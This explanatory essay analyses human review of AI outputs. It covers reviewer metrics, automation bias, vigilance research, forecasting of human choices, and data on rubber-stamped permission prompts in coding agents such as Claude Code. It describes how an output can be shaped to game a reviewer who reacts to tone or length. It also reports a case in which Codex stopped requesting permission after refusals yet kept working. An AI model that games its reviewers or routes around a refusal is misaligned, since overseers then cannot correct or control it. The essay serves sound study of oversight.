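# Human review of AI outputs: predictable choices, gaming and automatic approval

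## What human reviewers of AI outputs do and how their work is measured

In human review of AI outputs, a person called a reviewer must approve, reject or change what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. Employers, hospitals and software firms use review to guard against AI mistakes, and some laws require it. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

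*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human review of AI outputs as part of human oversight, which it defines as deliberate work in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it makes harm rarer or less severe. By that standard, having a person review outputs doesn't by itself make oversight effective, because a reviewer can click through thousands of them without reducing harm.

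### Three reviewers

A hiring manager who receives a list of applicants scored by an AI system can read the applications and treat the score as one opinion among several, or can simply invite the top ten to interview. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined hiring tools of this kind. Its findings in *Recruitment rewired* (2026) suggest that many employers leave such decisions to the software, without what UK law counts as meaningful human involvement. According to *When the computer says no*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Blake Morgan, many employers had believed that the AI only supported a human decision. Hiring managers also get little feedback, because rejected applicants never start the job and nobody learns what the firm lost by wrongly rejecting someone.

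A clinician has more to check the AI's output against. Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute haemorrhage, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at both the scan and the tool's output, then decides under time pressure. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention. In the same example, a senior radiologist audits decisions later, and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy that can occur after a hospital installs a system.

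The programmer's case involves many more decisions, most of them small. An AI coding agent edits files and runs commands, often stopping to ask for permission before a step. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these permission prompts. One, who had to click something every ten seconds, complained that this "kind of defeats the point of being faster". The researchers then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because people were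 describing their own conduct.

### Approving, sampling and rating

The manager, the clinician and the programmer each review an output before it takes effect. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, uses the common term "human-in-the-loop" for this review of each output. In "human-on-the-loop" monitoring, a supervisor instead watches the system's behaviour in aggregate. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier taxonomy that distinguishes the two more sharply. A person in the loop is part of the process that produces the result, whereas a person on the loop stands outside that process and corrects it. On this view, a reviewer who routinely approves everything is only part of the process and provides no oversight.

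The labour needed to approve every output grows with the number of outputs, so many organisations check a sample instead. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. The tutors read anonymised logs and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students had already read the answers, so this feedback could at best improve later conversations. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. Sampling can also miss rare bad outputs. If one output in a hundred is bad, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no bad outputs.

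People also rate outputs so that developers can train a model on the ratings. They score an answer or pick the better of two, and training makes the model more likely to produce what they preferred. The tutors' feedback came close to this, though the lecturer wanted to establish its quality first and the course team used it only once to update the assistant. An approver who misjudges an output lets through only that output, but raters who share a weakness for long answers can push a model towards length in everything it writes.

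In practice, one person may do several of these kinds of work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found that they set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The permission prompt is one of several points at which these developers can check an agent's work, so a developer who approves it quickly may have decided to check later.

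### The four rates

Four numbers describe a reviewer's work. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are bad, meaning that the reviewer should reject them. The *approval rate* is the share of outputs the reviewer approves. The *detection rate* is the share of bad outputs the reviewer rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of good outputs the reviewer rejects. Changing an output counts as rejecting it, because the output does not take effect as proposed. The table gives an invented example of a reviewer checking 100 outputs.

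| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Bad outputs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All outputs | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The error rate is 10% and the approval rate is 87%. The detection rate is 40% (4 out of 10), and the false rejection rate is 10% (9 out of 90).

Real reviewers can behave much like this. In tests of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that judges teaching videos, researchers planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21% of cases) than after seeing a correct output (17%). The detection rate defined above counts only rejections, so it excludes doubts that reviewers keep private.

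The approval rate is the easiest of the four to obtain, since any log will yield it, and the least informative. Write *e* for the error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false rejection rate. Then

approval rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*).

Very different reviewers can have the same 87% approval rate. A reviewer who rejects 13% of outputs at random, without reading any, will have that rate and catch on average 1.3 of the 10 bad ones. A flawless reviewer will also have it if the AI system's error rate is 13%. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, but for the same reason, that rate alone cannot show whether those users were paying attention. Calculating the other three rates requires knowing which outputs were bad, so the *EduPanel* researchers planted bad outputs themselves.

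The false rejection rate deserves as much attention as the detection rate. In the table, review lowers the share of bad outputs among those that take effect from 10% to about 7%, but 9 of the 13 rejections are mistakes. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review pays only if

*e* × *d* × (cost of a bad output approved) > (1 − *e*) × *f* × (cost of a good output rejected).

With the table's numbers, review is worthwhile only if approving a bad output does at least 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer's detection and false rejection rates stay the same, the required ratio rises to about 25. A missed haemorrhage may well be harmful enough to meet it, but a clumsy, reversible edit to a file probably isn't. A reviewer who was once useful can therefore start to do more harm than good as the AI improves.

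A reviewer can always raise the detection rate by rejecting more of everything. To separate strictness from skill, Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a framework that psychologists use for any job of telling signals from noise. Its measure of skill, sensitivity, is

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The reviewer in the table has a *d′* of about 1.0. The one who rejects at random has a *d′* of zero, however many outputs that person turns down. Where the reviewer sets the bar for rejection is a separate quantity, the criterion, and a person can move it without getting any better or worse at spotting errors.

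### Automation complacency and automation bias

A low detection rate can come from two habits, which writers often treat as one. *Automation complacency* means checking a system less because it is usually right. *Automation bias* means following a system's suggestion despite contrary evidence that the reviewer has or could easily get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

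Reviewers may approve a wrong output out of complacency, which is a failure to look, or out of bias, which is a failure to give what they see its proper weight. Suppose two radiologists approve the same wrong reading. The complacent one has seen the tool get 200 scans right and signs off the next without studying the image. The biased one studies it, notices a pale area that looks like blood, and still defers to the tool's "no haemorrhage". The two failures overlap, because the evidence that one "could easily get" includes evidence that a complacent person never fetched. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. It found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The distinction still matters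 when choosing a remedy, since more time per output may help a reviewer who is not looking but do little for one who looks and then defers to the tool.

### Watching machines before AI

Psychologists began to study this kind of work during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they were on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and reported when it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the frequency as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on military monitoring, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the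 rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it fully. A telephone message encouraging people to try harder also raised it sharply, but warning them in advance of a "danger zone" had no effect. Researchers still disagree about what declines. In some experiments people get worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, while in others they can still tell the difference but become more reluctant to report skips. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, also raises the possibility that people stop looking for a while. Unlike Mackworth's participants, who responded only to skips, a reviewer of AI outputs has to give a verdict on every output, and so can give one without having looked.

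In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) based an argument about design on Mackworth's results. Engineers in process plants automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so the designer has given people the part of the job they do worst. Alarms can monitor the system, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer weighs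 more factors, and does so faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over because they rarely use them. The argument is reasoned from industrial plants and is not supported by measured detection rates. It applies most strongly where checking an answer takes the same ability as producing it, and less where checking is easier, as when a programmer can see that a command will delete the wrong folder.

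### Prediction, automatic approval and gaming

Human review of AI outputs raises three separate questions: whether the reviewer's decisions can be predicted, whether approval is automatic, and whether someone can game the review. They have different answers, but are easy to merge into a general suspicion that the human reviewer is a formality. *Predictability* is how well a choice can be forecast from stated information, compared with always guessing the most common choice. Approval is *automatic*, or rubber-stamping, when the reviewer would have approved the output even if it had been bad. *Gaming* is shaping or selecting an output for its effect on the reviewer's verdict rather than for its quality.

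The predictability of a reviewer's decisions does not show whether the reviewer approves outputs automatically. Suppose an AI system is right 99 times in 100 and its reviewer catches every mistake. Someone who always guesses "approve" will be right 99% of the time, but the approvals are not automatic, because the reviewer rejects the one bad output. Now suppose another reviewer rejects every output that arrives while the phone is ringing and approves the rest unread. An observer who cannot hear the phone can do no better than always guess the most common decision, yet these approvals are automatic because they do not depend on the quality of the output.

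There is no reason to game a reviewer who approves everything, since a bad output gets through without any disguise. Gaming requires a reviewer whose verdicts depend on some feature of the output, and that may well be an attentive person who reads every answer and trusts the ones that sound confident. Being able to predict the verdicts helps the gamer only when the prediction is based on features that can change without affecting quality, such as tone, length or a file's name. If a radiologist's verdicts depend only on whether there is actually bleeding, someone who knows the truth about each scan can predict them perfectly but can get approval only by being right. Training on many thousands of ratings can exploit a preference too weak to show in any one of them, so gaming doesn't require accurate predictions of single decisions.

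Each question also requires different evidence. A log of past choices is enough to test a forecast of reviewers' choices. To show that approval is automatic, an investigator needs outputs already known to be bad. To show gaming, the investigator has to change an output's appearance without changing its quality, or find cases where approval rises but quality does not.

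## When human choices can be predicted

How well a forecaster can predict a reviewer's choices depends on what the forecaster knows. Some forecasters know only the task and what most people do in it. They can guess that a programmer will let a coding agent list the files in a folder, because most programmers presumably would. Others know one person's past choices, for example that a hiring manager has never interviewed an applicant with a two-year gap in employment. A forecaster may also know only what the AI suggested.

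### Scoring a forecast against the commonest choice

If a reviewer approves 97% of outputs, a forecasting program with 97% accuracy has done no better than always guessing "approve". A fairer score measures how much of the remaining error the forecaster removes:

skill = (accuracy − share of the commonest choice) / (1 − share of the commonest choice).

Skill is 0 for a forecast that always guesses the most common choice and 1 for a perfect forecast. For this reviewer, a forecast that is 98% accurate has a skill of one third.

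Accuracy can also fail to show what a forecaster knows. Suppose a reviewer saw 1,000 outputs and rejected 30, and a forecaster had marked 50 of the 1,000 as risky. If 20 of the 30 rejections are among those 50, the forecaster can clearly tell which outputs are more likely to be rejected. But even a risky output has a 60% chance of approval, so the forecaster still does best by guessing "approve" every time, and accuracy stays at 97%.

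For this reason researchers often ask for probabilities and score them by *log-loss*. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what the person actually did, and average this over all the choices. A lower score is better. In the example, a forecaster who gives every output a 3% chance of rejection scores 0.135, while one who gives the risky outputs 40% and the others about 1% scores 0.089.

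Many studies compare a model with equal guessing, which gives every option the same probability and has a log loss of ln *k* for *k* options, or 0.693 for two. Beating this baseline is a weak result when one choice is much more common than the others. If one of two options is chosen 3% of the time, for example, predicting 3% for every case removes four fifths of the loss without using any information about individual cases.

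### Machines that guessed heads or tails

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs built machines that played matching pennies by predicting a person's next choice from past choices alone. In this game, two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked. David Hagelbarger's machine tracked eight states of the game, defined by whether it had won each of its last two plays and whether it had repeated its choice between them. For each state, it counted whether repeating or switching would have won more often. It followed the count if it had won both of its last two plays in that state, followed it with a 75% chance if it had won one of them, and chose at random if it had lost both.

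Claude Shannon's simpler machine tracked the opponent's wins and switches. If the opponent had done the same thing the last two times a pattern came up, the machine predicted a repeat. Otherwise it chose at random. When colleagues connected the two machines, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays (53.3%), according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). Luck alone would produce so large a surplus far less than once in a million such runs. Tian and colleagues built a successor that estimates how many steps ahead a player is reasoning, and it beat 27 of 30 volunteers over repeated play. A small edge on each play can be enough to win a long match, so the program need not have guessed nine choices in ten.

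People playing matching pennies against the machines had every reason to be unpredictable. A player who chooses at random, with even odds, will break even on average against any machine, but people drift into patterns. A reviewer has no such reason to hide a pattern and, unlike a player, is judging cases that have right and wrong answers. The machines' results show that a short record of past choices can give a forecaster an edge, but we can infer little from them about how large that edge would be for verdicts that depend on the case.

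### Formulas that imitate experts

Expert judgement does depend on the case, but psychologists have found that simple formulas can imitate it. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. Such a formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights derived from the psychologist's own judgements rather than the true diagnoses. Goldberg asked when the formula would be more accurate than the person it imitates.

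Imitation can beat the original because it leaves out the expert's inconsistency. Measure accuracy as correlation with the truth. Let *R* be the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula's, and *m* the formula's accuracy. The formula misses part of the expert's judgement, and *u* is the correlation of that remainder with the truth. Then

expert's accuracy = *R* × *m* + √(1 − *R*²) × *u*.

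If the remainder is only noise, for instance from tiredness or distraction, *u* is zero and the expert's accuracy is *R* × *m*. With *R* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.5, the expert scores 0.4 and the formula that imitates the expert scores 0.5. The expert does better than the formula only if the remainder contains enough real insight to raise *u* above about 0.17.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that formulas fitted to judges had done better than the judges themselves, as had formulas fitted to the true outcomes. Even formulas with random weights did better than real judges, as long as each clue counted in the right direction. A fitted formula that outperforms an expert has therefore not necessarily captured how the expert thinks. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes later extended the argument to weights chosen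 by intuition.

These results apply to outcomes and clues that can be coded as numbers, as when someone predicts a student's grades from test scores. A reviewer who telephones an applicant learns something that isn't in the formula, and this will show up in the part of the reviewer's choices that the formula doesn't predict. The formula also fails on the rare case that breaks the usual pattern, which may be the case an employer wants a person to catch. Still, a reviewer's departures from a predictable pattern may be mostly noise, so they aren't necessarily the valuable part of the work.

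### Centaur and its critics

A formula of this kind covers one expert doing one task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict choices across much of experimental psychology with a single model, which they called Centaur. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next response.

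The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average log-loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice a participant actually made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. This is a clear improvement, but much remains unpredicted, even in short laboratory tasks with a fixed set of answers.

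In this test Centaur saw both the task and the participant's earlier choices, so the score doesn't show which it relied on. Some critics suspected that it mostly continued patterns in the sequence of choices, much as Shannon's machine had. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* by training smaller models on the same data and then removing parts of the text. On their scale, 1 meant no loss of predictive information and 0 meant no better than treating every option as equally likely. Without the instructions, the models still scored 0.84. When the researchers also blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the score fell to −0.12. With only the past choices left, it was −0.26.

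Across these 27 experiments, the models relied mainly on the content of the task. Past choices alone had worked in two tasks that earlier critics examined, but not on average. The test measures what these models use, and a model trained only on past choices might make better use of them. A log of a reviewer's clicks could also be enough to predict their choices when nearly every click is the same, though mainly because guessing the most common choice would usually be right.

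Other critics object to what Centaur's designers infer from its accuracy. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without offering any theory of the thinking behind it. The paper adds that nobody has tested people on the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the structure of one well-known learning task, without training them on the task. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

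Both objections leave the forecasts as accurate as before, but they count against using a good forecast to infer how the person decided. A regulator looking at a reviewer's record would face the same problem. An accurate forecast isn't enough to steer the choice either, because that also requires knowing what would change it.

### What makes choices harder to predict

People are much more predictable in some tasks than in others. For each task, *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) compared models' forecasts of human choices with a baseline that gave every option equal probability. The table gives the best model's log-loss on four of the tasks.

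| Task | Equal guessing | Best model | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options with several features | 0.693 | 0.206 | 70% |
| Choosing repeatedly between two uncertain rewards | 0.693 | 0.390 | 44% |
| Deciding which information to reveal before picking a route | 1.634 | 1.458 | 11% |
| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes | 1.386 | 1.344 | 3% |

The last two tasks have more options than the first two, which makes choices harder to forecast. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so the number of options can't account for the whole gap. In the card task, participants have to work out from feedback that the rule has changed, and a forecaster has to guess when each of them will notice. A reference model designed for that task reached 0.840, which suggests that people's choices in it were more predictable than the general models' scores indicated.

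Hou also found that the openly available model that sorted the cards best predicted people's choices worse than treating every choice as equally likely. Knowing the right answer helps a forecaster only to the extent that people find it too. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that models trained to follow instructions or to reason predicted people slightly less well than the versions from before that training. A chat assistant used to simulate a reviewer is therefore likely to be somewhat less accurate because of this training.

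Open-ended answers are even harder to predict. A forecaster may be confident that an editor will change a paragraph without knowing what the new wording will be. The research includes few such answers because they are difficult to score. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which people read computer code, a task close to the work of many reviewers. Centaur matched the participants' answers better than Llama did. But the researchers left out studies with long free-text answers, so the result covers only short answers, ratings and yes-or-no questions. A tool that predicts whether a programmer will approve a change may not be able to predict the comment that comes with a rejection.

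Forecasts also get worse in new situations. When Oh and Gobet tested fourteen trained models on new participants in familiar experiments, all of them beat the best model without such training. On eighteen experiments that the models had never seen, only three of the models did. Centaur predicted well after a modest change, scoring 0.42 (lower is better) on a gambling task with three options when its training had included similar tasks with two. On logical reasoning, which its training had left out, it scored 1.65, roughly what equal guessing among five options would give, though this still beat untrained Llama's 1.92. A forecast of a reviewer's choices based on months of routine outputs may therefore fail when an unusual output arrives.

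People also differ from one another, and general facts about a person barely help to predict their choices. The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues used a larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The researchers gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on predictions of individual choices was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

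A person's own past choices may reveal more, at least within one task. Oh and Gobet point out that these collections do not follow the same person from one experiment to another, so it is unknown whether those choices carry over to other tasks. A manager's record of approving invoices may therefore be little help in predicting how the same manager will treat job applicants.

### Two equally predictable reviewers

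Two hypothetical reviewers, Anna and Ben, work at a bank where an AI system suggests granting or refusing each loan. Half of the applicants should get a loan. Anna reads the file and reaches the right verdict 95% of the time, whatever the AI suggested. Ben follows the suggestion 95% of the time, whatever the file contains. A forecaster who knows the facts of each case can predict Anna's verdicts with 95% accuracy, and one who knows only the AI's suggestions can predict Ben's equally well. Always guessing the most common verdict would be right about half the time, so both forecasts have a skill of 0.9.

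The bank's log probably records only the AI's suggestions and the reviewers' verdicts. The bank can use it to calculate how often each reviewer agreed with the AI, but that rate depends heavily on how good the AI is.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the suggestion when it is right | 95% | 95% |
| Follows the suggestion when it is wrong | 5% | 95% |
| Follows overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time | 86% | 95% |
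| Follows overall, if the AI is right 99% of the time | 94% | 95% |

With the better AI, the two logs look almost the same. Anna's choices can now be predicted from the AI's suggestion alone, even though she ignores it, because the suggestion nearly always matches the facts. In one trial, an AI agent's leanings predicted what analysts later recommended, but this alone doesn't show whether the analysts were more like Anna or Ben.

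What separates them is how they treat wrong suggestions. Take all the cases with the same suggestion *s*, say "refuse", and calculate

*D*(*s*) = P(follow | *s* is right) − P(follow | *s* is wrong),

where P means probability. Anna's *D* is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and Ben's is zero. In the language of probability, Ben's verdict is independent of whether the suggestion is right, given the suggestion. If following a suggestion counts as approving an output, *D* is simply the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. A reviewer who rejects 40% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones has a *D* of 0.30.

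It is essential to calculate *D* separately for each AI suggestion, so that only cases with the same suggestion are compared. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an investigator who pools all the cases will find that Ben grants loans to 86% of the applicants who should have them and to only 14% of those who shouldn't. That difference comes entirely from the AI, but it makes Ben look like a careful judge of credit. Pooling can also hide a reviewer who checks every suggested refusal but accepts every suggested grant without checking.

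The investigator has to treat everything the AI displays as part of its suggestion. Suppose the bank's system also gives a confidence score, and Ben begins to overrule the system whenever the score is low. If low-confidence suggestions are more often wrong, his *D* will rise above zero even though he still hasn't opened a file. A simple rule in the software could do the same job. To find out whether Ben contributes anything of his own, the investigator would need to compare cases with the same suggestion and the same confidence score.

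A *D* of zero can be the fault of whoever designed the review rather than of a careless reviewer. If the bank shows its staff only the suggestion, even the most conscientious of them can't tell whether it is right.

A high *D* doesn't guarantee that review is worthwhile either, because false rejections can outnumber corrected errors once the AI is accurate enough. When the AI is right 90% of the time, out of every 1,000 suggestions Anna corrects 95 wrong ones and overturns 45 right ones. When it is right 99% of the time, she corrects between 9 and 10 and overturns about 50.

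Applicants should therefore want a reviewer whose verdicts can be predicted from the facts of the case, since similar cases then get similar verdicts. A reviewer whose verdicts can be predicted from their own record may be following a good rule, such as always refusing applications without proof of income, or a bad one, such as always refusing applicants from a certain street. Predictability from the AI's suggestion is a fault when the reviewer would have followed the suggestion even if it had been wrong. Ben may still make good decisions if the AI is good, but the bank could get slightly better ones without him.

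## What automatic approval is and how often it happens

Ben, the loan reviewer, is a clear example of automatic approval because he follows the AI's suggestion whatever the file contains. Whether an approval is automatic depends on what the reviewer would have done with a bad output, so an investigator can't tell from the approval alone.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use similar reasoning to distinguish the roles people play around AI systems. They call a mandatory sign-off a gate because no output takes effect without it, however routine the signing has become. Every output therefore depends on the person who signs, but that doesn't make them a safeguard. Baum and Laux also discuss a supervisor who watches a system and could stop it but sees no reason to. This supervisor leaves the output unchanged but still provides protection, because they would have vetoed a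 defective output, whereas someone approving automatically would have let it through.

An approval can be automatic for one kind of error and not for another. A programmer may approve a coding agent's file reads without checking them, but still stop at a command that deletes a folder. Asking which errors a reviewer would have let through is therefore more exact than asking whether the approval was automatic.

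The definition also doesn't depend on how much effort the reviewer makes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which draws on 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A programmer who reads only the prompt, however carefully, will approve a harmful script as readily as a harmless one. Most approval prompts in commercial products likewise show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

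### Trust, speed and the power to refuse

Approving without looking can be reasonable. A programmer may run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from damaging anything outside, and then approve whatever it asks to do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Their trust is justified if the sandbox works. But approving a request without reading it is still automatic approval, and all the protection comes from the sandbox, so a company would be wrong to count these approvals as a second safeguard.

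A fast approval isn't necessarily automatic. Among the same practitioners, 31.8% check which file a request names and 25.2% look at the command or the title. If an agent asks to delete something outside the project, a one-second look at the path may be enough to catch it. Response times are good evidence of automatic approval only when someone approves faster than anyone could read the prompt.

The definition assumes that the reviewer could have refused. If a manager orders a clerk to sign every decision the AI sends, the clerk will sign good and bad decisions alike but may know which are bad, so training the clerk to look harder wouldn't help. Baum and Laux list authority, information and ability as conditions for a human role to be effective. Sometimes a refusal has little effect because the software finds another way to proceed. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex, OpenAI's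 coding agent, eventually stopped making requests after the developer had refused several, but kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach was consistent with the refusals.

### What an approval rate can show

A perfect reviewer and one who rejects at random can have the same approval rate. If 30 of 1,000 outputs are bad, both could approve 97%, but the perfect reviewer would catch all 30 bad ones and the random reviewer would catch about one.

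An approval rate does put a ceiling on the detection rate, provided that someone knows the error rate. Reviewers can't catch more bad outputs than they reject, so

detection rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / error rate.

If a reviewer approves 97% of outputs and 3% are bad, the reviewer may have caught all of the bad ones or none, so we can't judge the reviewer from the approval rate. If 30% were bad, the reviewer would have caught at most a tenth of them. If only one in 1,000 were bad, the reviewer would have rejected at least 29 good outputs per 1,000 and would look too strict. A high approval rate is therefore strong evidence of lax review only where bad outputs are known to be much more common than rejections.

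### Approvals in everyday use of Claude Code

Much of the evidence comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but took the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. In the same announcement, it made an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. The check judges the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

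But nobody has published the share of real prompts that users should reject, and dangerous commands may well be rarer than 3 in 100. The older figure of 93% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. The two figures are weak evidence of a trend, since the models, the users and the mix of prompts may all have changed in between.

Before a larger task, Claude Code can present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of commands. Anthropic sees this as evidence that users look harder at plans than at commands, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Of these, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, 54% said that its approach was wrong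 or overcomplicated, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Even perfectly attentive users would produce Anthropic's figures if 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection.

Users' settings are easier to interpret. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic added that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as one allowing every Python script. Such a rule lets harmful scripts run as well as harmless ones, so it is automatic approval by design. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

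Users approve automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, users also interrupt the agent more often, from about 5% of its work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may work well for edits the user can undo, but stepping in after the agent has deleted a database is too late.

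Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had shown too little for an informed decision (some incidents involved both). These counts can't show how often reviewers catch bad commands, because people seldom report the ones that were stopped.

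### One dangerous command among the prompts

To measure detection, Anthropic needed commands it knew were bad. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

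The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
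| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, but would have caught about 16 if their failures had been unrelated to the check's. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%, assuming that people behaved the same way with the check in place.

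The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many approvals were automatic. Assume that anyone who approved the dangerous command would also have approved the harmless one it replaced. Then, with *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false rejection rate,

share of approvals that are automatic = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

Anthropic gave no false rejection rate for the testers. If they never rejected a harmless command, 86% of their approvals would have been the same had the command been obviously dangerous. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, which is how often real users reject prompts of any kind, the share is 89%. The 3% figure would also give a *D*, the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, of about 0.11, which means the testers' verdicts depended slightly on what the prompts contained.

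Testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Unless the number of prompts before the command was randomized, some of that fall could come from differences between the testers who got the command early and those who got it late. A decline during sessions can't explain most of the misses, because about five testers in six approved the command even early on.

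### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

With 1,053 testers, chance could plausibly move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger source of doubt. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a folder, so a developer whose own files are at stake might check more carefully. But the command was probably easier to catch than mistakes in ordinary work, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like a sensible next step.

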